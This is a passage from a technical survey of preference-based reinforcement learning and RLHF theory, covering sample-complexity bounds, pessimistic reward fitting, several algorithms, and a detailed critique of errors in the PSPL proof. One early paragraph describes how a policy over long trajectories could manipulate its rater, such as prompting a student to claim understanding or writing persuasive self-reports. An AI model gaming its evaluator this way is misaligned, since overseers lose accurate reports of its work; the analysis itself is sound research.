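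Longer runs are also harder to choose between, since one agent may be faster and the other safer. In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) let raters call two trajectories incomparable, and treat this answer as evidence of a conflict between goals. A single score per trajectory can't represent incomparability, because any two scores are either equal or ranked. Common practice is to discard incomparable pairs, which removes the cases where the goals conflict most. But keeping them makes training harder. Drago and colleagues prove that, with two or more goals, no model that handles incomparability sensibly has a convex loss, so training may settle on a solution that isn't the best fit.

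A longer trajectory can also give a policy more ways to influence its rater. The policy chooses what to report, and in a conversation it also affects what the user says. Lang and colleagues' judge had to infer from the student's words how well the lesson had gone, so a teacher could gain by prompting the student to say "I get it now", whether or not the student had understood. Small changes at each turn also add up. Lang and colleagues prove that the KL divergence between two policies' trajectories is the expected sum of their per-turn divergences, so a drift of 0.5 nats per reply becomes 5 nats over ten replies.

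But extra steps can also reveal flaws in a policy that a single response would not. A confident tax answer may persuade a rater who sees only that answer, but not one who also sees a rejection from the tax office in the next message. Whether length helps the policy or the rater depends largely on where the additional evidence comes from. A log that the agent can't edit makes deception harder, while a longer account written by the agent gives it more chances to persuade.

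## How many comparisons does it take to find a good policy?

The number of comparisons a learner needs to find a good policy depends on how complicated the reward is, how well the data cover good behaviour, and whether the learner can choose what raters see. This is true even if raters can judge long runs reliably and their choices follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. In *offline* learning, the dataset is fixed in advance, while in *online* learning, the learner can run policies and request new comparisons.

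### What counts as success

Let J(π) be the expected true reward of a policy π. Suppose a learner runs policies π₁, …, π_T over T episodes and then outputs a final policy π̂. Two measures of its losses are

$$\text{cumulative regret}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[J(\pi^\star)-J(\pi_t)\big],\qquad \text{simple regret}=J(\pi^\star)-J(\hat\pi)$$

Cumulative regret counts every loss made during learning, whereas simple regret counts only how far the final policy falls short of the best one. *Best-policy identification* is the task of using as few comparisons as possible to find a policy whose simple regret is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

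For example, a developer has 1,000 trial conversations to choose between two tax assistants, worth 0.8 and 0.6 per conversation. Splitting the trials evenly gives a cumulative regret of 100. Assigning 950 of them to the better assistant reduces the regret to 10, but leaves little evidence about the other. If the chosen assistant then handles a million conversations, choosing the wrong one loses 200,000 in value. Lowering the chance of that mistake by one percentage point reduces the expected loss by 2,000, far more than the extra 90 lost in the trials.

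Simple regret therefore suits a model that developers train first and deploy afterwards. Cumulative regret matters more when the learner experiments on real customers or patients. A bound on cumulative regret also bounds simple regret, because if we pick one of the learner's T policies uniformly at random, its expected simple regret equals the cumulative regret divided by T. If cumulative regret grows as c√T, then (c/ε)² episodes are enough to bring expected simple regret down to ε.

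### When the best-fitting reward chooses the wrong reply

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) proves that a policy trained on the best-fitting reward can fail however much data it has. The paper's example has four possible responses, which could be four replies to a tax question. Guessing the user's residency lowers a reply's reward by 1 point, and including a worked example raises it by 0.1. The reward model is given each reply's features and must learn how much each feature changes the reward.

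Suppose that 9,999 of 10,000 comparisons are between replies 1 and 2, which both guess the residency and differ only in the worked example. They show that the example is worth about 0.10, give or take 0.04. The remaining comparison, between replies 2 and 3, is the only evidence about guessing. Reply 2 is one point worse, but under Bradley–Terry it still has a 27% chance of winning. If it wins, the best fit gives guessing the highest value the model allows, which is 1.36 points under Zhu and colleagues' limits on the weights.

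| Reply | Guesses residency | Worked example | True reward | Best-fit score | Lowest plausible score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | −0.9 | 1.46 | −1.38 |
| 2 | yes | no | −1.0 | 1.36 | −1.48 |
| 3 | no | no | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | no | yes | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.06 |

The best-fit policy gives reply 1 and loses one point compared with reply 4. More comparisons between replies 1 and 2 don't help, because they contain no information about guessing. The average shortfall therefore stays at about 0.27 or more in large datasets of this kind, and Zhu and colleagues prove that it is at least 0.1 for any dataset size.

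*Pessimism* means choosing the policy that does best under the lowest reward estimate consistent with the data. If guessing lowered a reply's reward by 1.48 points, reply 2 would still beat reply 3 about 19% of the time, so a single win can't rule out a penalty that large. Replies 1 and 2 therefore get very low scores in the last column, and the pessimistic policy correctly gives reply 4. With only 100 comparisons, the value of the worked example would be uncertain by about 0.4, and the pessimistic policy would give reply 3, which loses only 0.1.

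Raters never saw reply 4. The data cover it only because it differs from reply 3 in the same way that reply 1 differs from reply 2 and, under the model's assumptions, a worked example has the same value in both pairs.

The dataset is also deliberately lopsided. If one comparison in every hundred tested guessing, the best-fit policy would soon get it right too. Zhu and colleagues say that Gao and colleagues observed this failure in their experiments on over-optimisation. The falling gold scores are consistent with this failure, but those experiments didn't test whether rarely compared features caused the fall.

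### Why pessimism needs less coverage

Let Ĵ(π) be the lowest plausible value of a policy. The simple regret of the pessimistic policy π̂ splits into three parts:

$$J(\pi^\star)-J(\hat\pi)=\big[J(\pi^\star)-\hat J(\pi^\star)\big]+\big[\hat J(\pi^\star)-\hat J(\hat\pi)\big]+\big[\hat J(\hat\pi)-J(\hat\pi)\big]$$

The middle part can't be positive, because π̂ has the highest Ĵ of any policy. If the true reward is among the plausible ones, the last part can't be positive either, because Ĵ is then never higher than a policy's true value. This leaves only the first part, which is how far pessimism lowers the best policy's score below its true value. The data therefore need to cover the best policy but not the many bad ones. With a best-fit reward instead, the last part can be large, because the learner is more likely to pick a policy whose score is overestimated.

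For a reward that is a weighted sum of d known features, Zhu and colleagues' bound for n comparisons is, up to a constant,

$$J(\pi^\star)-J(\hat\pi)\ \lesssim\ \kappa\,\Lambda\,\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

Λ is small when the comparisons cover the best policy's features well, and κ measures how hard it is to infer reward gaps from choices. Halving the regret takes four times as many comparisons. Zhu and colleagues also prove that no method can improve the dependence on Λ, d and n by more than a constant factor.

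In a language model, the features can be the outputs of the last hidden layer. According to Liu and colleagues, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model has 4,096 of them. Zhu and colleagues assume that these features stay fixed, but developers usually train the whole reward model. Zhu and colleagues note that it may not be possible to implement their algorithm directly for neural networks, and they suggest approximations such as a penalty for moving away from the starting policy.

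Pessimism also needs a baseline when the data are comparisons, because comparisons give information only about differences in reward. Without a baseline, a single reply's plausible reward has no lower limit. The example uses reply 3 as the baseline and fixes its score at 0.

### Covering whole trajectories

Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, extend pessimism to comparisons of trajectories and to more general reward models. Their algorithm, FREEHAND, fits a reward to the data by maximum likelihood and keeps every candidate that explains the raters' choices almost as well. It then looks for the policy with the best worst case:

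$$\hat\pi=\arg\max_{\pi}\ \min_{r\in\mathcal R(\mathcal D)}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}[r(\tau)]-\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\mu}[r(\tau)]\Big)$$

Here 𝓡(𝓓) is the set of remaining rewards and μ is a reference distribution of trajectories. If μ is the behaviour in the dataset, then with high probability the final policy is at least as good as that behaviour. When the environment's dynamics are known and the true reward is among the candidates, the simple regret after N comparisons is at most a constant times

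$$\kappa\sqrt{\frac{C_{\mathrm{tr}}\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{N}},\qquad C_{\mathrm{tr}}=\max_{\tau}\frac{d^{\star}(\tau)}{\mu(\tau)}$$

|𝓡| stands for the effective number of candidate rewards, and C_tr compares how often the best policy and the data produce each complete trajectory. Zhan and colleagues show that C_tr can equal C^H when the ratio for individual steps is only C. In the earlier corridor example, C_tr was 1,024 with ten obstacles. With twenty it would be about a million, and so would the factor by which the number of comparisons grows. This is a worst case, since a reward model that generalises across trajectories may need much less coverage.

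Zhan and colleagues also prove that good coverage of individual steps isn't always enough, even when the reward is a sum over steps. For example, suppose a corridor has two obstacles, and half the runs in the data go left at both while the other half go right at both. One possible reward gives 1 point for going left at the first obstacle and takes away 1 point for going left at the second. Another does the reverse. Both give every run in the data a total of 0, so raters split evenly under either reward.

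The best policy is left then right under one reward, and right then left under the other. Each earns 1 point under its own reward, but the data can't show which reward is correct. If the two rewards are equally likely, every policy earns 0 on average, 1 point less than the best policy for the correct reward, however many comparisons there are. Yet the step ratio is only 2, because each single turn appears in half the runs.

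Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, prove that step coverage is enough for offline learning from preferences in an important case, as Jia and colleagues did for estimating a policy's value. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) had interpreted Zhan and colleagues' result as showing that trajectory coverage is essential.

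The difference appears to be where the data come from. Ren and Xie assume that every run came from a single policy that chose each action from the current state alone. If such a policy goes left half the time at each obstacle, a quarter of its runs go left then right, and those runs distinguish the two rewards. Zhan and colleagues allow any collection of trajectories, including runs pooled from one robot that always goes left and another that always goes right. Preference datasets for language models often pool responses from several models, so they may not meet Ren and Xie's condition. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that, for language models, step coverage is usually almost as demanding as trajectory coverage.

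When Ren and Xie's conditions hold, about H⁴C_sa/ε² trajectories are enough to learn a good policy from total scores, where C_sa is the step ratio and each step's reward is between 0 and 1. They prove that the H⁴ factor is unavoidable, even with two actions and no randomness in the environment. Seeing only totals instead of a reward for each step multiplies the regret by H, or the number of trajectories by H² (100 for a ten-step task). The bound for comparisons depends on H and C_sa in the same way, but also includes constants from the preference model.

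### Letting the learner choose the comparisons

An online learner can collect the missing runs itself. The simplest case is a *dueling bandit*, in which the learner repeatedly picks two options and sees which one a rater prefers. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) describes this as preference-based reinforcement learning with episodes of length H = 1. With longer episodes, the learner has to pick policies instead of picking trajectories directly, and must also learn where the policies' actions lead.

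Dueling Posterior Sampling, which Novoseller and colleagues published in 2020, keeps a probability distribution over possible environments and rewards. In each round, it draws two environment-reward pairs from this distribution, runs the best policy for each, and asks a rater to compare the two trajectories. Novoseller and colleagues proved an asymptotic bound on cumulative regret for environments with finitely many states and actions. Because the bound describes regret as learning continues indefinitely, a developer can't use it to calculate how many comparisons to collect.

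Dueling RL, by Saha, Pacchiano and Lee, has a bound for finite amounts of data. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compare its requirements with those of their own algorithm, REGIME. Leaving out constants, logarithms and some shared factors, the number of comparisons each needs is

$$N_{\text{Dueling RL}}\approx\frac{|S|^2|A|\,d+\kappa^2d^2}{\varepsilon^2},\qquad N_{\text{REGIME}}\approx\frac{\kappa^2d^2}{\varepsilon^2}$$

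|S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. Dueling RL asks for a comparison in every round, including rounds in which it is mostly learning how the environment works. REGIME learns that without raters. It first explores the environment to build a model of the dynamics, then repeatedly looks for the two policies whose expected features differ in the way its planned comparisons cover least. After running all the chosen pairs, it sends the trajectories to raters in one batch, fits a reward, and finds the best policy for it.

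With 1,000 states, 10 actions, 20 features and reward gaps of at most 1, the first expression gives about 200 million divided by ε², and the second about 10,000 divided by ε². These are upper bounds with factors missing, so the ratio between them doesn't predict the actual reduction in comparisons. REGIME needs about as many trajectories in total as Dueling RL, but most of them don't need labels, and raters don't have to wait while the system trains.

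REGIME's main assumption is that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. Chen and colleagues avoid that assumption and show that about C_cov·d·H³/ε² episodes are enough to learn online from total scores. Here C_cov is coverability, and d now measures the complexity of the candidate functions. They report that comparisons can be as efficient as total scores, subject to the limits on end-of-trajectory feedback described earlier.

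### Using an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm

Wang, Liu and Jin ask whether learning from preferences requires specialised algorithms. They place an interface called P2R (Preference-to-Reward) between the raters and an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm, which trains as if it were receiving numerical rewards.

At the start, P2R runs a random policy once and keeps the resulting trajectory, τ₀, as a fixed baseline. It also keeps a set of reward functions that are still plausible. When the learning algorithm needs a reward for a trajectory τ, P2R checks whether all the plausible functions give nearly the same value for r(τ) − r(τ₀). If they do, it returns that value without asking for a comparison.

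If the functions disagree, P2R collects many comparisons of τ with τ₀ from raters and converts the share τ wins into a reward gap. For example, if τ wins 73 times out of 100, the gap under the Bradley–Terry model is about 1. P2R returns this estimated gap and discards reward functions that don't fit it.

The number of disagreements is limited, because each one rules out some reward functions. With Bradley–Terry raters, P2R needs about

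$$\frac{d_{\mathcal R}^2\,\kappa^2}{g(\varepsilon)^2}$$

comparisons. Here d_𝓡 is the *eluder dimension*, roughly the number of times a learner can be surprised before it has pinned down the reward, and g(ε) is the largest reward error that the learning algorithm can tolerate. Training for more episodes doesn't increase this number, and the learning algorithm needs no more episodes than it would with true rewards.

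This suggests that preferences are not fundamentally much harder to learn from than rewards, but the rule for converting win rates to reward gaps must be known. Wang, Liu and Jin prove that the best policy can be impossible to identify even with only two candidate rules. Suppose a risky plan succeeds 60% of the time, and raters prefer success to a safe result 73% of the time and the safe result to failure 88% of the time. Under Bradley–Terry, these rates correspond to reward gaps of 1 and 2, so the risky plan is worth 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2 compared with the safe one. If 88% instead corresponded to a gap of 1.2, the risky plan would be worth +0.12, so the same rater choices can make either plan the better one, depending on the rule.

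### Why bounds grow exponentially with the reward range

The factor κ appears in nearly all of these bounds. For the Bradley–Terry model, it is

$$\kappa=\max_{|x|\le R}\frac{1}{\sigma'(x)}=2+e^{R}+e^{-R}$$

where R is the largest possible gap between two total rewards. The slope σ′(x) shows how much the raters' choices change when the gap changes slightly. It is close to 0 when raters almost always pick the same winner, which is why Jia and colleagues' bound for comparisons also grew exponentially.

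If raters compare the same two trajectories N times, the standard error of the estimated gap is about 1/√(N σ′(x)). Reducing it to 0.1 takes the following numbers of comparisons.

| True gap | Chance that a rater picks the worse trajectory | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 400 |
| 1 | 27% | 509 |
| 5 | 0.67% | about 15,000 |
| 10 | 0.0045% | about 2.2 million |

At a gap of 10, raters make a mistake about once in 22,000 comparisons, and the only way to tell a gap of 10 from a gap of 11 is by how often those mistakes occur. If each step is worth up to 1 point, the largest possible gap grows with the length of the episode, so κ can grow exponentially with episode length. Many bounds contain κ², which grows even faster.

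The exact size of a large gap often doesn't matter, because a policy that is better by 10 points is clearly better. The size does matter when a policy's outcomes depend on chance, because the learner then has to weigh a rare disaster against frequent small gains. The bounds have to allow for such cases.

The exponential growth also depends on which pairs the raters see. Suppose the rewards of two trajectories differ by 10, and nine other trajectories are evenly spaced between them. Raters can then compare each trajectory with the next, so the rewards in each pair differ by only 1. Estimating the total gap with the same standard error of 0.1 takes about 5,100 comparisons for each of the ten pairs, or 51,000 in total instead of 2.2 million. P2R instead compares everything with one random trajectory, so as the policy improves, the outcomes of more of its comparisons become nearly certain.

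Zhan and colleagues (2024) reduce the exponential factor by having raters compare single actions instead of trajectories. They assume the rater judges each action by the total reward that would follow if the agent acted perfectly afterwards. R is then the most reward that one mistake can lose. If an episode is worth up to 20 points but a single mistake loses at most 2, κ falls from about 485 million to 9.5. Like Knox and colleagues' regret model, this approach relies on raters recognising good decisions.

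### A faster rate when the objective includes a KL penalty

All the bounds above that depend directly on ε grow as 1/ε², so halving the regret takes four times as many comparisons. The growth can be slower if the goal is the usual RLHF objective with a KL penalty of strength β. Let J_β be this objective and π_β the policy that maximises it. For any policy π,

$$J_\beta(\pi_\beta)-J_\beta(\pi)=\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\beta)$$

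If π is the exact optimum for a reward model with small errors e, the right-hand side is approximately Var(e)/(2β), with the variance taken over the policy's responses. The shortfall therefore scales with the square of the errors. Quadrupling the number of comparisons halves the errors and cuts the shortfall to a quarter, so the number needed for a shortfall of ε grows as 1/ε.

Suppose β = 1, the reference policy gives each of two replies half the time, and the true reward gap is 1. If the reward model estimates the gap as 1.1, the shortfall is about 0.00095. If it estimates 1.05, the shortfall is about 0.00024, so halving the error cuts the shortfall to about a quarter. Without the penalty, an error causes a shortfall only when it reverses the ranking of two replies, but the shortfall can then be nearly as large as the error. In this worst case, halving the error only halves the shortfall.

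The penalty reduces the shortfall caused by small errors because it stops the policy from switching completely between two nearly equal replies. This works only when the errors are small compared with β. With β = 0.02, as in InstructGPT, it takes about 10,000 comparisons of the same two similar replies to estimate the gap between their rewards even to within 0.02. The shortfall is also measured against the best *penalised* policy, which may get much less true reward than the best policy overall.

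### The bounds side by side

These bounds are more useful for showing what makes learning harder than for deciding how many comparisons to collect. With 4,096 features, reward gaps of up to 5, perfect coverage and a target regret of 0.1, Zhu and colleagues' formula gives about 9 billion comparisons, even without its unknown constant. The rankings for InstructGPT's reward model contained at most about 1.2 million comparisons. The bounds in the table leave out constants and logarithms, and some also leave out powers of H.

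| Method | Setting | Main assumptions | Comparisons for simple regret ε | Can it be run? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic fit, Zhu and colleagues | Offline, single responses | Known features; data cover the best policy | κ²Λ²d/ε² | Yes for simple linear models; neural networks need approximations |
| FREEHAND, Zhan and colleagues | Offline, trajectories | True reward among the candidates; known dynamics; data cover the best policy's trajectories | κ²C_tr log\|𝓡\|/ε² | Planning is computationally hard in general; an approximate version is feasible |
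| OPAC, Ren and Xie | Offline, trajectories | One data-collecting policy; step coverage; suitable reward and value functions | H⁴C_sa/ε², times preference-model constants | Requires fitting rewards and values together in every round |
| Dueling RL, Saha, Pacchiano and Lee | Online, trajectories | Finite states and actions; known features | (\|S\|²\|A\|d + κ²d²)/ε² | Requires raters throughout training |
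| REGIME, Zhan and colleagues | Online exploration, then one batch of labels | Known features; a way to learn the dynamics without rewards | κ²d²/ε² | Requires a search over pairs of policies |
| P2R, Wang, Liu and Jin | Online, trajectories or single steps | Known preference model; small eluder dimension | κ²d_𝓡²/g(ε)² | Works with ordinary algorithms, but must track all plausible rewards |

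## How does posterior sampling search for the best policy, and does its guarantee hold?

Developers often have a large set of old comparisons and a budget for some new ones. FREEHAND uses only the old set, while Dueling RL and REGIME start without one. Agnihotri and colleagues designed Posterior Sampling for Preference Learning (PSPL) to use both old and new comparisons. It learns from N offline comparisons, collects one new comparison in each of K rounds, and then outputs a policy. The goal is low simple regret, which measures how far the final policy falls short of the best one and ignores losses during the rounds.

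PSPL is a Bayesian method. It starts with a *prior*, a probability distribution over possible worlds, and uses data to update it to a *posterior*. Each possible world consists of a reward function and a transition rule (the dynamics).

### Two ways for a rater to be wrong

In PSPL's model, the true reward of a trajectory is a weighted sum of d known features, ⟨φ(τ), θ⟩, where θ contains the unknown weights. The rater has slightly different weights, ϑ, and compares trajectories with those:

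$$\vartheta\sim\mathcal N\!\left(\theta,\tfrac{1}{\lambda^2}I\right),\qquad P(\tau_0\succ\tau_1)=\sigma\big(\beta\,\langle\phi(\tau_0)-\phi(\tau_1),\vartheta\rangle\big)$$

Here β measures how consistently the rater follows their own scores, and is unrelated to the KL penalty. At β = 0 the rater chooses at random, and at a very high β they almost always pick the trajectory they score higher. The other parameter, λ, measures how close those scores are to the true reward. Each of the rater's weights differs from the true weight by a random error with standard deviation 1/λ.

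Suppose two replies are worth 0.75 and 0.25, and each has its own weight. A rater who knows the true rewards picks the better reply 73% of the time if β is 2, and 99.3% of the time if β is 10. About 24% of raters would score the worse reply higher if λ is 2, and practically none would if λ is 50.

More comparisons average out the careless choices that come from a low β, but they don't help with a low λ, because a rater keeps the same mistaken weights throughout. A reward model learns the resulting systematic mistakes as if they were correct.

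PSPL needs values for both parameters. Agnihotri and colleagues suggest estimating β by maximum likelihood, or from how varied the actions in the offline data are. The second method takes varied actions as a sign of a careless rater, but actions may also vary because several policies produced the data. Agnihotri and colleagues acknowledge that λ can't really be estimated, since one rater in one environment provides only a single example of the error.

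### One round of the algorithm

PSPL works as follows:

1. Update the priors with the offline data. Transitions in the trajectories give information about the dynamics, and comparisons give information about the reward.
2. Draw two worlds at random from the posteriors.
3. Compute the best policy for each world as if that world were the real one.
4. Run each policy for one episode in the real environment.
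5. Ask the rater which of the two trajectories is better.
6. Update the posteriors and return to step 2.

Updating the dynamics is mostly counting. Suppose users answered a question about residency in 7 of 10 offline runs. If the prior counts as two imaginary runs, one with an answer and one without, the posterior average is 8/12, or 67%. The chance of an answer might be 60% in one sampled world and 75% in another.

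For the reward, suppose a tax assistant has three plans: asking about residency, looking up the rule, and guessing. There are three possible worlds, and in each one a different plan is worth 1 and the other two are worth 0. The "Before" column shows the probability of each world given the offline data.

| Best plan in this world | Before | After, if β = 1 | After, if β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask | 50% | 30% | 1% |
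| Look up | 30% | 48% | 74% |
| Guess | 20% | 22% | 25% |

If PSPL redraws the second world until it differs from the first, it compares asking with looking up in 51% of rounds, asking with guessing in 33%, and looking up with guessing in 16%. The most plausible plans are therefore compared most often, but guessing still appears in 49% of rounds.

Suppose PSPL draws the world where asking is best and the world where looking up is best, and the rater prefers looking up. With β = 1 and a rater who knows the true rewards, the probability of this choice is 27% in the world where asking is best, 73% where looking up is best, and 50% where guessing is best. Multiplying these by the earlier probabilities and rescaling to a total of 100% gives the third column. A more consistent rater provides stronger evidence, as the last column shows.

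### Where the printed algorithm differs from the idea

PSPL's term "top-two" comes from top-two Thompson sampling, an algorithm for choosing among fixed options. That algorithm repeats the second draw until it favours a different option from the first, whereas PSPL's printed rule repeats it only until the parameters differ. Rewards and probabilities are continuous, so two draws practically always differ and the rule has no effect.

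Both worlds can then have the same best policy. If each row in the table stood for a group of worlds with slightly different rewards, 38% of rounds would compare a plan with itself. With single replies, we learn nothing about the reward from such a round. With longer episodes we might, because two runs of the same policy can turn out differently.

Without an effective redraw, PSPL samples its policies the same way as the algorithm in *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which also makes two independent draws. PSPL then differs mainly in how it models the rater and uses offline comparisons.

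After the last round, PSPL draws one more world and outputs the best policy for it. Choosing the most probable world would be better in this example. If training stopped after the round above with β = 1, a random draw would lead to the wrong plan 63% of the time, compared with 52% for the most probable world. Random draws help PSPL explore during training, but exploration is no longer useful once training has ended.

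### An approximate version that can be run

The reward posterior has no simple formula because it combines normally distributed weights with logistic choices. Agnihotri and colleagues therefore replace each random draw from the posterior with a fit to randomly altered data, a technique called *bootstrapping*.

An ordinary fit would find the most probable combination of true weights, rater's weights and dynamics. It would minimise a loss with one term for the rater's choices, one for the observed transitions, one for the priors, and

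$$\frac{\lambda^2}{2}\,\|\theta-\vartheta\|^2$$

which ties the true weights to the rater's. At λ = 50, even a small difference between the two is costly, so the fit trusts the rater. At a low λ, the true weights can stay closer to the prior.

To produce a random world, the bootstrapped version keeps each online comparison with 75% probability and each offline comparison with 60% probability, and adds noise to the prior terms. It does this twice per round, which gives two fits and two policies. If several raters supplied the data, each can have their own β and λ.

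The fits disagree most where evidence is scarce. If only two offline comparisons involve guessing, 16% of fits will leave out both. If 20 do, only about one fit in 90 million will leave out all of them.

In large datasets, however, the random omissions produce less variation than the exact posterior would. If the model is right, keeping each comparison with probability p gives about (1 − p)/p of the exact posterior's variance, which is one-third for p = 75% and two-thirds for p = 60%. The bootstrapped version may therefore explore less than the exact algorithm. Agnihotri and colleagues chose the probabilities that performed best, but their theorem covers only the exact algorithm.

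### What the theorem promises

Let S be the number of states, A the number of actions and H the number of steps in an episode. The theorem gives the following bound on simple regret, with probability at least 1 − 3δ₁:

$$\text{simple regret}\ \le\ \sqrt{\frac{20\,\delta_2\,S^2AH^3\log(2KSA/\delta_1)}{2K\big(1+\log(SAH/\delta_1)\big)-\log(SAH/\delta_1)}}$$

$$\delta_2=2\exp\big(-N(1+\gamma)^2\big)+\exp\big(-\tfrac{N}{4}(1-\gamma)^3\big)$$

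Here γ bounds the chance that the rater prefers the worse trajectory, and δ₂ is meant to be the chance that the offline data indicate the wrong policy. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the bound shrinks as √(S²AH³/K) when the offline data are fixed. It also shrinks exponentially as N increases.

The theorem assumes that the two trajectories in every offline pair differ in true reward by at least some amount Δ_min. Agnihotri and colleagues call this assumption mild because developers can remove identical trajectories, but two different conversations can also be equally good.

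In an example with 6 states, 2 actions, 20 steps and δ₁ = 0.05, the bound after 1,000 rounds would be about 89 if the offline data were useless and δ₂ were 1. No policy can lose more than 20 points, so that bound would be uninformative. Lowering it to 2 would take about 3.2 million rounds. With 1,000 offline comparisons and γ = 0.16, the bound instead falls below 10⁻²⁹ after the same 1,000 rounds, almost entirely because δ₂ is so small.

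Agnihotri and colleagues describe this as the first Bayesian guarantee on simple regret for preference-based reinforcement learning. Zhan and colleagues had already proved a non-Bayesian guarantee that REGIME finds a good policy from trajectory comparisons. The main novelty is combining online learning with offline comparisons from an imperfect rater.

### How the proof works

A line-by-line re-derivation of the appendix in the 21 April 2026 preprint reveals several problems. They don't come from a published critique, and the authors may have answers to them. Agnihotri and colleagues' paper was published in the AISTATS proceedings in May 2026, and its page on the conference site shows no correction.

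The proof starts from a useful property of posterior sampling. Given the data, the sampled world has the same probability distribution as the real one, so on average the best achievable value is the same in both. The expected shortfall of the final policy π̂ therefore equals the average amount by which its sampled world overrates it. Let Ĵ be a policy's value in the sampled world. Separating the chance of choosing the wrong policy from the size of the error gives

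$$\text{simple regret}\ \le\ \sqrt{\Pr(\hat\pi\neq\pi^\star)\ \cdot\ \mathbb{E}\big[(\hat J(\hat\pi)-J(\hat\pi))^2\big]}$$

The proof uses the offline comparisons to make the probability small, and the online rounds to make the squared error small.

For the probability, Agnihotri and colleagues construct a simple policy from the offline data. At each step, they count how often the winning trajectories visited a state and subtract how often the losing ones did. If this *net count* is high enough, the policy takes the action with the highest net count in that state. PSPL doesn't use this policy, but a posterior sample can be wrong at most twice as often as any policy built from the same data, so if the simple policy is usually right, a posterior sample must usually be right too. The appendix leaves out the factor of 2, but this changes only a constant.

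### Errors in the offline part

The bound on the rater's mistakes has the wrong sign in one place. With a probability of at least 1 − 1/N, according to the appendix, none of the rater's weights is off by more than

$$e=\frac{\sqrt{2\log(2\sqrt d\,N)}}{\lambda}$$

Let B be the largest possible size of a trajectory's features, which the appendix also uses to limit the difference between two trajectories. Errors of size e can shrink the gap that the rater sees from Δ_min to Δ_min − Be. The bound should therefore be

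$$\gamma=\exp\big(\beta Be-\beta\Delta_{\min}\big)+\frac1N$$

The appendix is correct on this point until the last simplification, where +βBe becomes −βBe. The printed bound therefore improves as the rater's knowledge gets worse, as the table shows for β = 10, B = 1, Δ_min = 0.1, d = 4 and N = 1,000.

| λ | Printed bound on the rater's errors | Bound with the sign corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.7% | above 100%, so no information |
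| 50 | 16% | 83% |
| 200 | 30% | 45% |
| A rater who knows the true reward | 37% | 37% |

With the corrected sign, the bound is useful only if λ is large compared with B/Δ_min. In this example, λ must exceed about 41 just to bring the exponential term below 1.

The net counts have a similar problem. For states that the best policy visits, the proof needs the net count to exceed (1 − γ)N/2. Its expected value in the proof is (1 − 2γ)N. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far a sum of random choices strays from its average, gives a chance of failure of at most

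$$\exp\Big(-\frac{N(1-3\gamma)^2}{4}\Big)\qquad\text{if }\gamma<\tfrac13$$

The appendix instead has exp(−N(1 + γ)²), which gets smaller as the rater makes more mistakes. With 100 comparisons and γ = 0.2, the printed formula gives a failure probability of about 10⁻⁶³, while the corrected one gives 1.8%. If γ is a third or more, the corrected argument gives no guarantee.

The proof also uses the same distribution for states that the best policy never visits, where it needs the net count to stay below the threshold. But a count with the same distribution can't be almost certain both to exceed a threshold and to stay below it. Agnihotri and colleagues may have meant to use a different distribution for those states, which would fix this particular step.

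A harder problem to fix is that these calculations treat each of the N pairs as evidence about every relevant state. In a real dataset, an important state may appear in only a few pairs, or in none.

Even visiting a state in every pair may not help. Suppose every conversation opens with the same request. Both trajectories in each pair then visit the opening state, so it appears in N winners and N losers and its net count is always 0. With 1,000 comparisons and γ = 0.1, the threshold is 450, so the constructed policy chooses at random among the actions that lost at least as often as they won. If there are only two actions and one won more often than it lost, the policy always takes the other.

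The formula for γ contains no visit counts, although Agnihotri and colleagues say their method accounts for coverage because sparse visits raise the bound on the rater's errors.

### Errors in the online part

To limit how much a sampled world can overrate a policy, the proof compares that world with the real one step by step. At a state s and action a, they can differ by

$$\big[\hat r(s,a)-r(s,a)\big]+\sum_{s'}\big[\hat P(s'\mid s,a)-P(s'\mid s,a)\big]\hat V(s')$$

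where V̂ is the expected future reward in the sampled world. The first bracket is the error in the reward, and the rest comes from errors in the dynamics. The appendix keeps only the errors in the dynamics.

This leaves out the reward, which the algorithm is supposed to learn from the comparisons. When a chatbot chooses a single response, for example, there are no dynamics to learn, so the appendix's expression would be 0 before anyone had made a comparison. A bound that included the reward error would probably depend on the number of features and on how informative the rater's choices are, as the bounds for Dueling RL and REGIME do, but neither appears in PSPL's rate in K.

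The rate also depends on how often PSPL visits each state and action. The appendix claims that in *every* episode, with high probability, the expected number of visits w(s, a) to each state–action pair satisfies

$$w(s,a)\ \ge\ 4H\left(1+\log\frac{SAH}{\delta_1}\right)$$

An episode has only H steps, so w(s, a) can't be more than H, but the right-hand side is always more than 4H. With the 6 states, 2 actions and 20 steps used above, the claim is that PSPL visits each of the 12 state-action pairs at least 758 times in a 20-step episode, but the average is less than 2 visits per pair.

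The appendix sums this impossible minimum over K episodes and divides by the total, which produces the 1/√K. The condition seems to come from an earlier analysis, where it applied to total visits over many episodes, not to the visits in each episode. Without this condition, the proof gives no rate at which the regret falls.

A bound on cumulative regret might still give a rate of 1/√K, but that would require a different proof, a final policy picked at random from the K rounds, and a rater with no lasting errors.

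### Can the theorem be true anyway?

A flawed proof can have a true conclusion, but two simple cases suggest that this theorem is false as stated.

In the earlier example of two replies worth 0.75 and 0.25, suppose PSPL starts with no information about which is better. With λ = 2, about 24% of raters score the worse reply higher. If the same rater also answers the online questions, as PSPL's loss function assumes, even unlimited comparisons would reveal only that rater's exact scores. Any learner would then pick the worse reply at least 24% of the time and lose at least 0.12 on average. This contradicts the theorem, under which regret approaches 0 as K grows, with a probability of at least 85% if δ₁ = 0.05.

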